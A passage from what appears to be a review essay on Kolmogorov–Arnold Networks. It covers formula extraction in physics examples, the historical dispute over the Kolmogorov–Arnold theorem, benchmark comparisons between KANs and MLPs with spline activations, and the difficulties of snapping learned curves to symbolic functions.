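Alice's [4,2,1,1] KAN reaches 98.7% accuracy. The edge from φ is inactive, from which she correctly concludes that the phase does not matter. Nearly all the other curves look straight or parabolic, so she restricts the function library to those two shapes and snaps the network automatically. Accuracy rises slightly, to 98.9%, and the software prints

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

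Dividing the equation by 21.06 leaves the boundary where it was and makes the two versions comparable.

| Term | Theory | Extracted formula ÷ 21.06 |
|---|---|---|
| αE | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 2 | 2.14 |
| Constant | −2 | −2.59 |
| α² | 0 | 0.17 |
| E² | 0 | 0.07 |
| α | 0 | 0.04 |
| E | 0 | 0.03 |

The extracted formula has the right structure. It includes the product αE, λ enters linearly with a coefficient only 7% too large, and the four terms that should be absent are small. However, the constant is 29% too large, so when α and E are both zero, the extracted boundary is at about λ = 1.21 instead of the theoretical λ = 1. The small terms partly offset this error elsewhere. For example, at α = 0 and E = 2, the extracted boundary is at λ = 1.04.

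Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice might cross out the small terms and round the coefficients to small integers, which would take her close to the true answer. Literal rounding gives αE + 2λ − 3 = 0, because −2.59 rounds to −3. A specialist could correct the constant to −2 by using the case α = 0, where the model reduces to one with a known transition at λ = 1. Collaboration should work this way, but the correction would come from the specialist's knowledge of the physics, since the fitted constant is closer to −3 than to −2.

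### A harder boundary

In the modified Aubry–André model, electrons can hop to distant sites, and a parameter p sets how quickly the hopping weakens with distance. The boundary is

λ cosh(p) = E + exp(p).

Here Alice has to do much more. Liu and colleagues give the accuracy after each decision:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a [4,2,1,1] KAN | about 75% |
| Train a [4,3,1,1] KAN instead | 98.4% |
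| Snap it automatically with a large library | 97.1% |
| Or prune it to [4,2,1,1] and continue by hand | 97.7% |
| Make every function linear or quadratic, except those of p | 97.7% |
| Guess that the functions of p are hyperbolic cosines | 96.9% |
| Or make the functions of p quadratic too | 95.4% |
| Theoretical boundary | 98.6% |

A [4,2,1,1] network failed when Alice trained it from scratch but did well when she obtained it by pruning a larger one. The shape was therefore adequate, and the first attempt failed because of the training. Someone who stopped after that attempt would have misjudged the complexity of the problem.

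Automatic snapping produced a long expression with sines, arctangents and a hyperbolic tangent. Each manual step made the formula shorter and usually less accurate. Liu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets the user trade accuracy for simplicity.

The hyperbolic cosine is the crucial guess, and it came from Alice, who in this version of the story already suspected it. Even with this help, the result does not look like the theory:

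6.92E − 6.23(−0.92λ − 1)² + 2572.45(−0.05λ + 0.95cosh(0.11p + 0.4) − 1)² − 12.96cosh²(0.53p + 0.16) + 19.89 = 0.

The true boundary contains the product λ cosh(p). This network could combine variables only by adding, so the product has to come from expanding a squared sum. The cosh in that sum has the argument 0.11p + 0.4 instead of p. A reader who did not know the theoretical formula would be unlikely to find it from this result.

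Alice is also a fictional user whose creators already knew the answers. Liu and colleagues contrast her with a user of ordinary symbolic regression, who has to choose a function library before seeing any curves. The localization examples do show that a KAN gives its user something to work with at every stage. Testing whether the user's interventions lead to right answers would require watching scientists use the method on boundaries they don't already know.

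### KAN 2.0 and structure short of a formula

*KAN 2.0*, which appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and in the journal Physical Review X in 2025, widens the aim beyond formulas because systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for a short equation. It treats a formula as the most detailed of three kinds of result. A scientist may also be satisfied to learn which variables matter, or how they group together.

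"KAN 2.0: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Meet Science" adds multiplication nodes, which make the products in a formula explicit, and a compiler that turns an accepted formula into a network, so a scientist can start from what is already known. If the user widens or deepens a compiled network, the new edges start as zero functions and receive no training signal, so the user has to perturb them slightly before training can change them.

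The tree converter uses derivatives of the trained function to look for groups of variables. If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), changing y has no effect on the slope in the x direction, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. If f(x, y) = g(x)h(y), the same test works on log|f|. More generally, if f(x, y) = F(g(x) + h(y)) for some function F, the ratio of ∂f/∂x to ∂f/∂y is a function of x times a function of y, because F′ cancels.

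A further test asks whether x and y affect f only through some combination of the two. If so, the direction of the gradient in x and y does not depend on the other variables. Take

f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)².

The function's gradient in the first two variables is 4(x₁² + x₂²) times (x₁, x₂), so its direction doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄. The software therefore groups x₁ with x₂, and likewise x₃ with x₄. It repeats the tests on larger groups and draws the result as a tree.

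The tests also apply to the knot formulas. For the slope λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²), the ratio of the derivatives with respect to μ_r and μ_i is (μ_r² − μ_i²)/(2μ_rμ_i). This is not a function of μ_r times a function of μ_i, so no KAN with a single hidden addition node can represent the slope exactly. This may partly explain why the [3,1,1] network's formula reached only 71.9% and the [3,2,1] network's reached 84.0%.

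*KAN 2.0* uses the trees as an intermediate step towards formulas. For qvB/m, a network trained on the four variables shows that the function is a product of one-variable factors. The user builds that structure into a second network, trains it and snaps its functions. But the tree converter does not require a KAN. It accepts any smooth function, and in the paper's two examples, MLPs also produced the correct trees. The paper also warns that the trees can vary with the random seed and the thresholds, and that training on function values does not guarantee accurate second derivatives. For example, adding ε·sin(x/ε) to a function changes its values by at most ε but its second derivative by as much as 1/ε.

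### Conserved quantities of an oscillator

A conserved quantity, such as energy, keeps its value as a physical system moves. If the state z changes according to dz/dt = f(z), then H(z) is conserved exactly when

f(z) · ∇H(z) = 0 for all z,

meaning that the system never moves in a direction in which H changes. For a mass on a spring in suitable units, position x and momentum p change at the rates p and −x. The energy ½(x² + p²) has gradient (x, p), and px − xp = 0.

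*KAN 2.0* represents H by a KAN and trains it to make this product zero at points drawn at random from a cube. The loss uses the gradient scaled to length one, because otherwise a constant H, whose gradient is zero, would bring the loss to zero without being useful.

The test case is an oscillator moving in a plane, with state (x, y, p_x, p_y). It has three independent conserved quantities:

- the energy of the motion along x, H₁ = ½(x² + p_x²)
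- the energy of the motion along y, H₂ = ½(y² + p_y²)
- the angular momentum, H₃ = xp_y − yp_x

The network had four inputs, two multiplication nodes and one output. Three runs with different random seeds each found a different one of H₁, H₂ and H₃. This is a clean result, because any function of conserved quantities is also conserved, so the network could easily have returned an uninformative mixture. The choice of shape probably helped, because each quantity is a sum of two products. The method needs the equations of motion as input, so it derives consequences of a known law rather than finding the law from observations.

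### Lagrangians and the risk of a wrong hint

A Lagrangian L is a function of position q and velocity q̇ from which the equations of motion follow. In many systems it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. *KAN 2.0* learns L by fitting the accelerations derived from it to the correct ones. The calculation divides by the second derivative of L with respect to velocity, so training becomes unstable when this derivative is near zero. To fix this, the paper compiles the classical kinetic energy, ½q̇², into the network as a starting point. For a pendulum, the cosine and the square then correctly came out at the top of the lists of candidate functions.

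A relativistic particle in a uniform field was harder. The software identified the potential energy but not the velocity term, which *KAN 2.0* gives as (1 − q̇²)^(−1/2) − 1, in units where the speed of light is 1. No single function in the library has that form, so a second small KAN, with its first function fixed to a square, was fitted to the velocity curve. The expected x^(−1/2) appeared among the top five candidates, but x^(1/2) had a higher r². The paper attributes this to imperfect training and recommends using prior knowledge to identify x^(−1/2) as correct, since kinetic energy should grow without limit near the speed of light.

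That hint is risky because, in relativity, the velocity term of the Lagrangian is not the kinetic energy. The textbook Lagrangian is −√(1 − q̇²) − V(q), where V is the potential energy, and its square root stays finite at the speed of light. The reciprocal root is right for this dataset only if the simulated accelerations came from a Lagrangian that contains it, as the paper implies by calling it the ground truth. A user who applied the same reasoning to measurements of real particles would have rejected the correct function for one that fits worse.

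In another of the paper's examples, an MLP was a better starting point than a KAN. The task was to rediscover a change of coordinates that simplifies the description of space around a black hole, which required learning one function of the distance from the centre. The MLP reached a loss of 10⁻⁸. The KAN, which with one input and one output is just a spline, got stuck at 10⁻³ because it joined a correct solution on one side to a mirror-image solution on the other. About one in three random seeds avoided this. The researchers then fitted a KAN to the MLP's solution and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

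### Correcting a law of elasticity

The most revealing test of prior knowledge in *KAN 2.0* uses a material law, which relates a material's deformation to the stress inside it. The deformation is described by a 3×3 matrix, F, that is close to the identity. The researchers generated data from a standard nonlinear law for rubber-like materials, then worked as if they knew only the linear law for small deformations.

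For the stress component P₁₁, they compiled the linear law, which gave a loss of 10⁻². Training the perturbed network only reduced this to 6×10⁻³. They then supplied the determinant |F|, which measures the change in volume, as an extra input. The loss fell to 2×10⁻⁴, and snapping gave

P₁₁ = 0.42(F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28 log|F|,

with a loss of 3×10⁻¹¹. This is the law that generated the data. The guess about the determinant made the difference, and an engineer who works with such materials might well have made it.

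For P₁₂, the linear law was a handicap. The network that started from it ended with

P₁₂ = 0.42(F₁₂ + F₂₁) + 0.44F₁₃F₂₃ − 0.03F₂₁² + 0.02F₁₂²

and a loss of 7×10⁻³, hardly better than the linear law itself. A network that started from random values found

P₁₂ = 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)

with a loss of 6×10⁻⁹, which is again correct. Since F₁₁ and F₂₂ stay close to 1 in these data, the linear law is a good approximation to the true one, and *KAN 2.0* suggests that training could not escape from its neighbourhood.

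The paper places little weight on having recovered the formulas, because the researchers' prior knowledge biased the process. It claims instead that the software makes guesses easy to test, and the evidence here supports that claim. The losses from the good and bad starting points for P₁₂ differed by a factor of about a million, so a user who tried both would have known which to keep. With noisy measurements, the gap would be much smaller.

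### The search for a new formula

The knot, localization and material studies all address problems with known answers. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case in which a KAN produced a new formula that an independent group then confirmed.

Some applications come closer to discovery than the early demonstrations. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University, its researchers and colleagues at the Southern University of Science and Technology studied hexagonal lattices in a 2025 paper in Advanced Science. Most materials get thinner when stretched, so they have a positive Poisson's ratio, but a lattice of hexagons with inward-pointing corners gets wider and has a negative ratio. The researchers simulated lattices with different angles and side lengths and trained a KAN that predicted the ratio with an R² of 0.986. They also obtained an explicit formula for the ratio in terms of the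 geometry.

An explicit expression could help someone design such a lattice. Engineers have known about inward-pointing honeycombs for decades, so the change of sign was not a discovery. Simulations contain little noise, so the exact law should fit better than 0.986. The result looks like a good approximation over the simulated range. To test it as a law, another group would have to try angles and side lengths outside that range.

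Work on the method has moved towards giving the software more of the background knowledge that Alice had to supply. In a conference talk, *Structure-Induced Interpretability in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Ruhle (2025) described using language models and image-recognition networks to propose candidate functions for a particular field, and promised an example from representation theory, a branch of algebra. Such a system could suggest a hyperbolic cosine to a user who had not thought of it. But, as with the relativistic particle, a plausible suggestion from physics could also override a better fit.

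## The case that the splines, not the architecture, do the work

Some critics think KANs do well on formulas simply because splines fit smooth curves well, so an MLP with splines should do just as well. If they are right, KANs' performance owes little to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem or to having a separate function on every edge. Doubts about the theorem's relevance are much older than KANs.

### The dispute over the theorem

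In 1987 the neural-network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could help explain multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989) that the theorem was irrelevant, and also gave their reasons in an MIT memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989).

One reason was that the theorem's inner functions are not smooth. A network that learns from examples has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, or it will neither generalize nor tolerate noise. The inner functions are so irregular that the memo compares them to hashing functions, which scramble data into a code. The other reason was that the outer functions depend on f. A useful network has fixed units and adjustable parameters, but Kolmogorov's outer function takes at least as many bits to describe as f itself, so replacing f with it does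 not simplify the problem.

Schmidt-Hieber proves a simplified version of the theorem with a trick that shows both problems. The proof interleaves the decimal digits of x and y, so that x = 0.27 and y = 0.91 give u = 0.2971. This takes only one-variable functions and a sum, because one function spreads x out to 0.2070, another spreads y out to 0.0901, and adding the results gives u. Since u contains the digits of both numbers, for any f(x, y) there is a one-variable function g with g(u) = f(x, y).

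All the information about f is now in g, and g can be rough even when f is simple. For example, if f(x, y) = y, then g(0.2999) = 0.99 but g(0.3) = 0, because y's digits change from 99 to 00. Schmidt-Hieber removes the jumps in g by coding the digits differently, though the inner function still has them. A deep ReLU network can approximate that inner function, but this uses most of its layers.

Kůrková (1991) replied in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* that a network only has to approximate f. Mathematicians usually construct very rough functions as limits of smoother ones, and a network can use one of the smoother functions instead.

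In Kůrková's construction, the inner functions are staircases made of S-shaped curves. Their flat steps divide the n-dimensional cube into small boxes, and the sum of the staircases gives each box its own range of values. The outer function maps each range to the value of f at some point in the corresponding box. This fails in the gaps between boxes, where the staircases rise from one step to the next, so Kůrková uses 2n + 1 shifted copies of the arrangement. Any point lies in a gap in at most n copies, so it lies inside a box in most of them.

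The resulting network has two hidden layers, with nm(m + 1) units in one and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the other, where m depends on the required accuracy and on how quickly f changes. For n = 4 and m = 10, the layers have 440 and 1,464,100 units. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that such a network needs more than m^(4+n) weights, although an efficient one needs only about mⁿ.

Kůrková's reply shows that the irregular functions do not prevent approximation. But Girosi and Poggio already accepted that multilayer networks can approximate any continuous function, and Kůrková acknowledges that other proofs need only one hidden layer. She says the advantage of her own proof is that it is direct and lets her count the units. The proof offers little support for KANs as readable networks, because the inner staircases only encode which box a point is in, and plotting them would teach a scientist nothing about f.

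Liu and colleagues concede that most researchers had dismissed the theorem as useless in practice. They respond that they expect functions in science to mostly break down into smooth steps, and they appeal to physicists' tendency to care more about typical cases than worst cases. But this expectation is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the theorem.

The same assumption also helps ordinary deep networks. Poggio and Liao (2018) consider functions of eight variables built up from functions of two, such as

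h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

They point out that certain deep networks can represent functions like this without the explosive growth in size that usually comes with many variables. So one of the theorem's original critics was using compositional structure to explain standard networks years before KANs. Liu and colleagues' reply is a good reason to try KANs on scientific formulas, but it gives no reason to expect them to beat an MLP whose one-variable functions are equally flexible.

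*Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (Dzhenzher and Freedman, 2025) leaves open a question about how regular the outer functions in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem can be. The answer would not settle what a trained KAN does, because a KAN's splines are smooth by design.

### A comparison at equal size and equal computation

In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) tested the spline explanation experimentally. They view a KAN layer as an ordinary fully connected layer with an unusual activation function. With G = 5 and k = 3, for example, every edge function is a weighted sum of eight B-spline basis functions, plus the silu term. If all the edges leaving a node share a grid, the layer first turns each input into eight spline values and then takes weighted sums of them, as an MLP would.

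Networks of the same shape are a poor basis for comparison. By Yu and colleagues' count, each KAN edge has 11 parameters in this case, against one for an MLP weight, and the difference in computation is greater still. They estimate that one edge needs

9k(G + 1.5k) + 2G − 2.5k + 3

arithmetic operations, which comes to 262, against two for an MLP weight. They therefore compared the networks at equal numbers of parameters and again at equal numbers of operations. On the second basis, the MLP can have about 130 times as many connections.

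The operation count is based on the official KAN code, which runs the full spline recursion on every edge. Only four of the eight cubic bumps are nonzero at any input value, so a program that computed only those four could narrow the gap in operations. The parameter count would stay the same.

Yu and colleagues trained many versions of each network and compared the best results at each budget. On images, for example, the MLPs had hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units and the KANs had 2 to 16.

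| Data | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 general machine-learning datasets | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, about level on 1 | Same overall pattern |
| 8 image datasets | MLP better on all | MLP better on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP better on both | MLP better on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP better on 1, KAN apparently on the other | MLP better on 1, apparently on the other too |
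| 8 formula datasets | KAN better on 7 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about level |

For each run, Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score at any point in training. This makes both kinds of network look better than they would in practice, because a user with new data could not choose the stopping point that way. They also repeated part of the comparison with LBFGS, an optimizer that uses the curvature of the loss. The MLP kept its advantage on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of beans, and the KAN kept its advantage on a dataset about income. They report no LBFGS check for the formula data.

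Yu and colleagues trained networks on data from eight functions in the original KAN paper and measured the root-mean-square error on test data. They call this task "symbolic formula representing", but they did not extract any formulas. Their results therefore compare how well the networks fit the data and don't show which network would make it easier to recover the function that generated it.

"KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison" also tested an MLP with learnable B-splines as its activation functions. Its hidden layers were only 10 or 20 units wide, to offset the parameters and operations that the splines add. This spline MLP matched or beat the KAN on all eight formula datasets, both at equal parameters and at equal operations. An ordinary MLP had lost to the KAN on seven of the eight at equal parameters, so the splines account for the KAN's advantage in accuracy.

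The same change brought the MLP level with the KAN on the two general datasets where the plain MLP had not been ahead, but it made little difference on images. On these classification tasks, Yu and colleagues also varied where they placed the splines. Accuracy hardly changed whether they put a spline on every connection or only on a layer's inputs or outputs, or whether the spline came before or after the weighted sum. This is the most direct evidence against the importance of putting the functions on the edges, though it comes from four classification datasets and not from fitting formulas.

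Liu and colleagues found that KANs, whose splines adjust locally, could learn a one-dimensional function one part at a time without forgetting, but this benefit did not carry over to handwritten digits. Yu and colleagues trained networks on digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. At 0.4 million parameters, the KAN ended with 95% accuracy on the last group and 0% on the other two, while the MLP scored 88% on the last group and 74% and 65% on the earlier ones. Images of different digits use the same pixels and much the same range of values, so local adjustment offers little protection against forgetting.

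### Translating between the two architectures

That a spline MLP can match a KAN is less surprising in light of the mathematics. A straight-line spline is a sum of ReLUs. For example, the triangular bump that rises from −0.2, peaks at 0.2 and returns to zero at 0.6 is

B(x) = [ReLU(x + 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.6)] / 0.4.

Powers of the ReLU likewise form a basis for smoother splines. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2026) uses this change of basis to rewrite a KAN as a "multichannel" MLP.

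Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs*, prove that KANs can be translated into multilayer perceptrons and vice versa. Three of the four also worked on the original KAN paper, so this is not a hostile account.

Replacing each MLP layer with two KAN layers turns an MLP into a KAN. In one layer, the edge functions are straight lines that reproduce the MLP's weights and biases. In the other, each node has one edge that applies the ReLU, and its remaining edges are zero. The KAN matches the MLP exactly on a bounded domain. A grid of two intervals is enough because the ReLU has a single kink. The KAN has the same width as the MLP and at most twice the depth, so for the ordinary ReLU it needs about six spline coefficients per MLP weight, regardless of the network's size.

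Every edge function in the KAN produced by this translation is a straight line, a ReLU or zero, so a person could identify each one at a glance. But the complete formula would be the original MLP written out in full, which is no easier to understand. One-variable edge functions therefore do not make a network readable unless it also has few edges and hidden quantities that mean something to the user.

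The opposite translation, from KAN to MLP, works only if the silu term is absent, because no finite combination of ReLU powers reproduces silu exactly. Ni and colleagues also leave the term out of their comparison. Wang and colleagues replace each edge function with G + 2k + 1 hidden units, one for each point of the extended grid. A layer of width W has W² edges, so the MLP has width (G + 2k + 1)W².

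They describe the MLP as larger by a factor proportional to the grid size, but the parameter counts they give for the theorem imply a larger factor. The MLP has on the order of G²W⁴L parameters and the KAN has GW²L, so the factor is GW². With W = 5, G = 5 and k = 3, the MLP needs 300 units per layer. Fully connecting two layers of that width takes 90,000 weights, compared with 200 spline coefficients in the KAN layer.

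Nearly all of the MLP's extra parameters are zeros. Each hidden unit serves a single edge, so if the MLP keeps the KAN's nodes as separate summing units, each hidden unit needs just one incoming and one outgoing connection. With only those connections, the MLP has 24 weights and 12 biases per edge, compared with the KAN's 8 spline coefficients. The KAN is still more compact, but by a modest factor. Wang and colleagues also say they do not know whether a cleverer deep MLP could do better than their construction.

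### Fast and slow variation

Although the two architectures can represent similar functions, Wang and colleagues found that they learn them differently. ReLU networks have a spectral bias: they learn the slow variations in a function before the rapid ones. This is partly because gradient descent moves faster in some directions than in others. For a two-layer ReLU network of width n, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates across these directions grows like n⁴, so doubling the width multiplies the ratio by 16.

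Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single KAN layer with d inputs, the ratio is at most a constant times d, however fine the grid. The bound excludes a few directions that do not affect the output, such as adding a constant to one edge function and subtracting it from another. The proof covers only one layer, and Wang and colleagues call their analysis simplified and heuristic.

Their experiments used deeper networks. In one, the target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points. KANs with enough depth and fine enough grids learned all ten at almost the same time, in 8,000 training steps. Deep, wide MLPs still had trouble with the higher frequencies after 80,000.

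They also solved the one-dimensional Poisson equation, a standard equation of physics, for the solution

u(x) = sin(πx) + (1/m)·sin(mπx),

with m between 2 and 32. The KAN had one hidden layer of 10 nodes, and its error barely rose with m. The MLP had six layers with 256 units in each hidden layer, and became extremely hard to train at m = 16 and 32.

This is an advantage over ReLU networks, but it seems to come from the splines, not the architecture. The proof works because the coefficients of a B-spline all have a similar influence on its curve, however fine the grid. A single KAN layer with one output is a sum of splines, one for each input. None of the MLPs in these tests had spline activations, so the experiments cannot show that splines on the edges would do better than splines at the nodes.

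A network that quickly learns rapid variation will also learn measurement noise, because noise varies rapidly. Wang and colleagues fitted random functions of two, three and four variables. The MLP did better on the smooth functions, while the KANs fitted the rough ones more closely in training but overfitted the harder cases. Training on ten times as much data reduced the overfitting.

### Later assessments

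Hou, Ji and colleagues make the broadest case against the architecture in *A Critical Assessment of Claims, Performance, and Practical Viability* (last revised September 2025). They conclude that KANs beat MLPs only in symbolic regression, that the benefit comes largely from B-splines, and that KANs are slower to train.

Hou and colleagues' conclusion should not count as a second confirmation of the ablation, because they present their performance evaluation as a synthesis of other groups' comparisons and take their central evidence from Yu and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also change the claim slightly, from fitting data to symbolic regression. A reader of their assessment alone could think that KANs had outperformed other models at discovering formulas, which Yu and colleagues' experiment did not test.

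Hou and colleagues propose using a KAN's failures to diagnose the data. They expect KANs to do well where the target is smooth, as mathematical functions usually are, and badly on images, text and audio. They attribute the poor results to smooth B-splines, which they say suppress high-frequency content. This explanation fits the pattern in Yu and colleagues' results but is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that KANs learn high frequencies more easily than MLPs. The explanation and the finding could both be partly right, because sharp edges in a photograph differ from rapid variation in the function a classifier has to learn. A test of Hou and colleagues' explanation would have to separate the two.

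Work on other families of curves supports a broader version of the spline argument. Noorizadegan and colleagues report a comparison by Farea and Celebi in which the best choice among B-splines, Fourier series and Gaussian curves varied with the differential equation. This suggests that the choice of curves can strongly affect a KAN's performance even when the edges stay the same, and that B-splines are only one good choice.

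A more recent comparison, *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026), has better controls for size and regularization. It compares a KAN with 8,148 parameters to three MLPs on the classification of stars. Two of the MLPs have 4,803 and 17,795 parameters. The third has a penalty on large weights, tuned to match the KAN's accuracy on clean data (about 95.6%), to test whether ordinary regularization can reproduce the KAN's robustness to noise. But all three MLPs use a fixed silu activation. Without an MLP that uses splines, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the splines from the effect of putting them on edges.

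### Whether a spline MLP is as readable

Defenders of KANs can reply that accuracy is not the only goal. A scientist might accept a slightly worse fit from a network that shows how each variable enters the result. Yu and colleagues did not try to interpret any of their networks, so their ablation does not test this argument. But a spline MLP also contains one-variable functions that a user could plot.

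What the plots would show depends on where the splines are. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, the options compare as follows, where s stands for a learned spline and a and b for weights:

| Design | What a node receives from x and y | Curves to plot | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | φ₁(x) + φ₂(y) | N² | None |
| MLP with splines on its inputs | a·s₁(x) + b·s₂(y) | N | N² |
| MLP with splines after the sums | s(ax + by) | N | N² |

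An MLP with splines on its inputs can produce plots identical to a KAN's. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), it can use the same three curves as the pruned KAN. In the knot example, where the KAN had a single hidden node, the MLP would have the same 17 curves up to scale.

The KAN is more flexible when several hidden nodes use the same variable, because it can send sin(πx) to one node and x² to another. The MLP has only one curve for x, which its weights can rescale but not reshape, so it would need a second copy of x or another layer to do the same.

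Splines are harder to interpret when they are placed after the sums, the usual position for an activation function. If a node computes s(x + 0.3y), a plot of s shows how the output depends on that mixture, and the user has to look up the weights to find out what the horizontal axis means. In the first layer of a KAN, the horizontal axis is always one of the original variables, which makes it easier to see what each measurement does. Deeper layers lose this advantage because their edge functions also act on sums of earlier results.

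For some formulas, the mixture is what the user needs. Because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, an MLP can represent a product with two nodes, leaving two parabolas to plot. A KAN without multiplication nodes needs six edge functions for the same identity. Training may not find such simple weights in either network, and the MLP, like the KAN, would need a sparsity penalty.

The reply about readability is therefore right that equal accuracy does not settle the matter, but other models can have one-variable plots too. Accuracy also affects readability because snapping depends on accurate curves, as in the pykan tutorial, so whatever makes the curves accurate also makes the formula easier to find. If the splines are mainly responsible for that accuracy, an MLP with splines might support extraction too.

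A fair test would train KANs and spline MLPs on data from known formulas, with a sparsity penalty and the same budget. It would then snap their learned curves to functions from the same library and count how often each network recovers the formula. Yu and colleagues compared fitting error but not formula recovery. For now, KANs have a practical advantage because pykan already provides the pruning, plotting and snapping tools that a user of spline MLPs would have to build.

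## Whether snapping finds the right formula

The original KAN paper did not measure formula recovery on its largest set of equations either. Liu and colleagues trained networks on dimensionless versions of 27 equations from the Feynman dataset. They compared MLPs with three kinds of KAN: unpruned, pruned, and built to a shape they had worked out by hand from the formula. Their table gives the networks' shapes and the lowest test error of each kind, but no extracted formulas.

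Liu and colleagues report that MLPs and KANs "behave comparably on average" on these data. An MLP had the lowest error on 9 of the 27 equations and a KAN on the other 18, but each equation had three KAN entries and only one MLP entry. They suspect that the equations are too simple for KANs to show an advantage.

A KAN did not need the formula's own structure to fit well. For √(1 + a² − 2a cos(θ₁ − θ₂)), the hand-designed KAN had an error of 0.24, while a pruned KAN with fewer layers reached 0.004. For arcsin(n sin θ), the hand-designed KAN had an error of 0.12 and a pruned KAN of exactly the same shape reached 0.0008, so a network that can represent the right formula can still train badly.

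### A decomposition nobody expected

One row of the table shows why recovery is hard to judge. In relativity, velocities u and v along the same line, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to

(u + v)/(1 + uv).

Liu and colleagues expected a KAN to need five layers for this, because it has to multiply, invert and multiply again. Pruning left a network with only two. They explain this by the identity

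(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v),

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities simply add. For u = v = 0.5, each rapidity is 0.549, their sum is 1.099, and its hyperbolic tangent is 0.8, as in the original formula. (The paper prints arctan instead of artanh, which would give 0.73.)

A KAN could therefore return a correct formula that looks nothing like the one in the textbook. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user who had never heard of rapidity might discover the concept this way. Their table doesn't show that the network found the rapidity identity. The identity needs only a [2,1,1] network, but the pruned network had shape [2,2,1], and the table doesn't list the functions its edges had learned.

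### Near-ties

Snapping compares curves over the range of values that reach an edge. Over a short range, very different functions can be almost identical. Take

x² and 200(1 − cos 0.1x).

Between −1 and 1, x² and 200 − 200cos(0.1x) differ by less than 0.001. The cosine expression also fits pykan's template c·f(ax + b) + d, with a = 0.1, b = 0, c = −200 and d = 200. But at x = 10 the parabola is 100 and the cosine expression is 91.9, and beyond about x = 31 the cosine expression starts to fall while the parabola keeps rising.

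Any smooth curve with a rounded peak or trough looks like a parabola close to that point, and a small value of *a* zooms in on it. In this example, dividing *a* by ten makes the gap a hundred times smaller. A hyperbolic cosine or a bell curve can approximate a square in the same way.

Goodness of fit alone is not enough to choose between such candidates. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-scaled cosine fits a square with an r² about 5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1. In the pykan tutorial, the correct function for the y edge, a square, had an r² about 3 × 10⁻⁷ below 1 even after the extra training, because the spline contained small errors. Those errors were larger than the difference between a square and this cosine.

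When candidate functions fit almost equally well, a preference for simple ones can decide between them, but not always correctly. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) switched this preference off in their experiments for *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They argue that a hand-assigned complexity score can decide near-ties regardless of how well the whole network performs, and so favour a function that is simpler but wrong.

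### Many sets of curves for one function

The edge functions of a well-trained KAN may not be the ones a user hopes to find, because different sets of curves can produce the same output. For example, a product of two positive numbers can appear as parabolas in one network and as logarithms and an exponential in another. Both forms are correct, and a user who knows the identities can simplify either to the product.

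Cases with infinitely many solutions are harder. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, by James Bagrow and Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont, gives a small example. The target is sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15, and the network has one multiplication node with two edges. The obvious solution puts sin x on one edge and 1/x on the other, but s(x)·sin x and 1/(x·s(x)) have the same product for any function s that is never zero.

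Bagrow and Bongard trained five standard KANs on this task. All five fitted well, with a mean squared error of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on test data. But no scaled and shifted sine or reciprocal matched any of the ten edge functions with an r² above 0.89. Pruning could not have helped, because each network already had only the two edges it needed.

Sums leave the same kind of freedom. If two hidden nodes feed the output through straight lines, one node can compute sin(πx) + x³ and the other −x³. The cubic terms cancel in the output but distort both plots. Extra depth adds to the problem because a network can stretch a quantity in one layer and undo the stretching in the next. In all these cases the splines are accurate, but the user has no recognisable curve to snap.

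### Errors that spread through the network

Even when the curves are recognisable, choosing the best match for each edge separately can give a poor formula. Suppose a hidden node holds h and the last edge computes exp(5h). If snapping an earlier edge raises h from 1 to 1.01, the output rises from 148.4 to 156.0. On an edge that leads straight to the output, the same error would add only 0.01. The r² of the snapped edge is the same in both cases, so ranking candidates by r² does not show how much the error affects the output.

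According to Sovrano and colleagues, an early edge with the wrong function also forces later edges to compensate for it, which may prevent the network from reaching the true formula.

Their first remedy, greedy in-context symbolic regression, tests each candidate inside the complete network:

1. Rank the edges that are still splines by importance and select the top one.
2. Put a candidate function on that edge, train the whole network briefly, and record its error on validation data.
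3. Restore the network and do the same for every other candidate.
4. Keep the candidate that gave the lowest error, and move on to the next edge.

Running 100 training steps for each of 25 candidates takes 2,500 steps per edge, compared with 200 for each ordinary stage of training in the same experiments.

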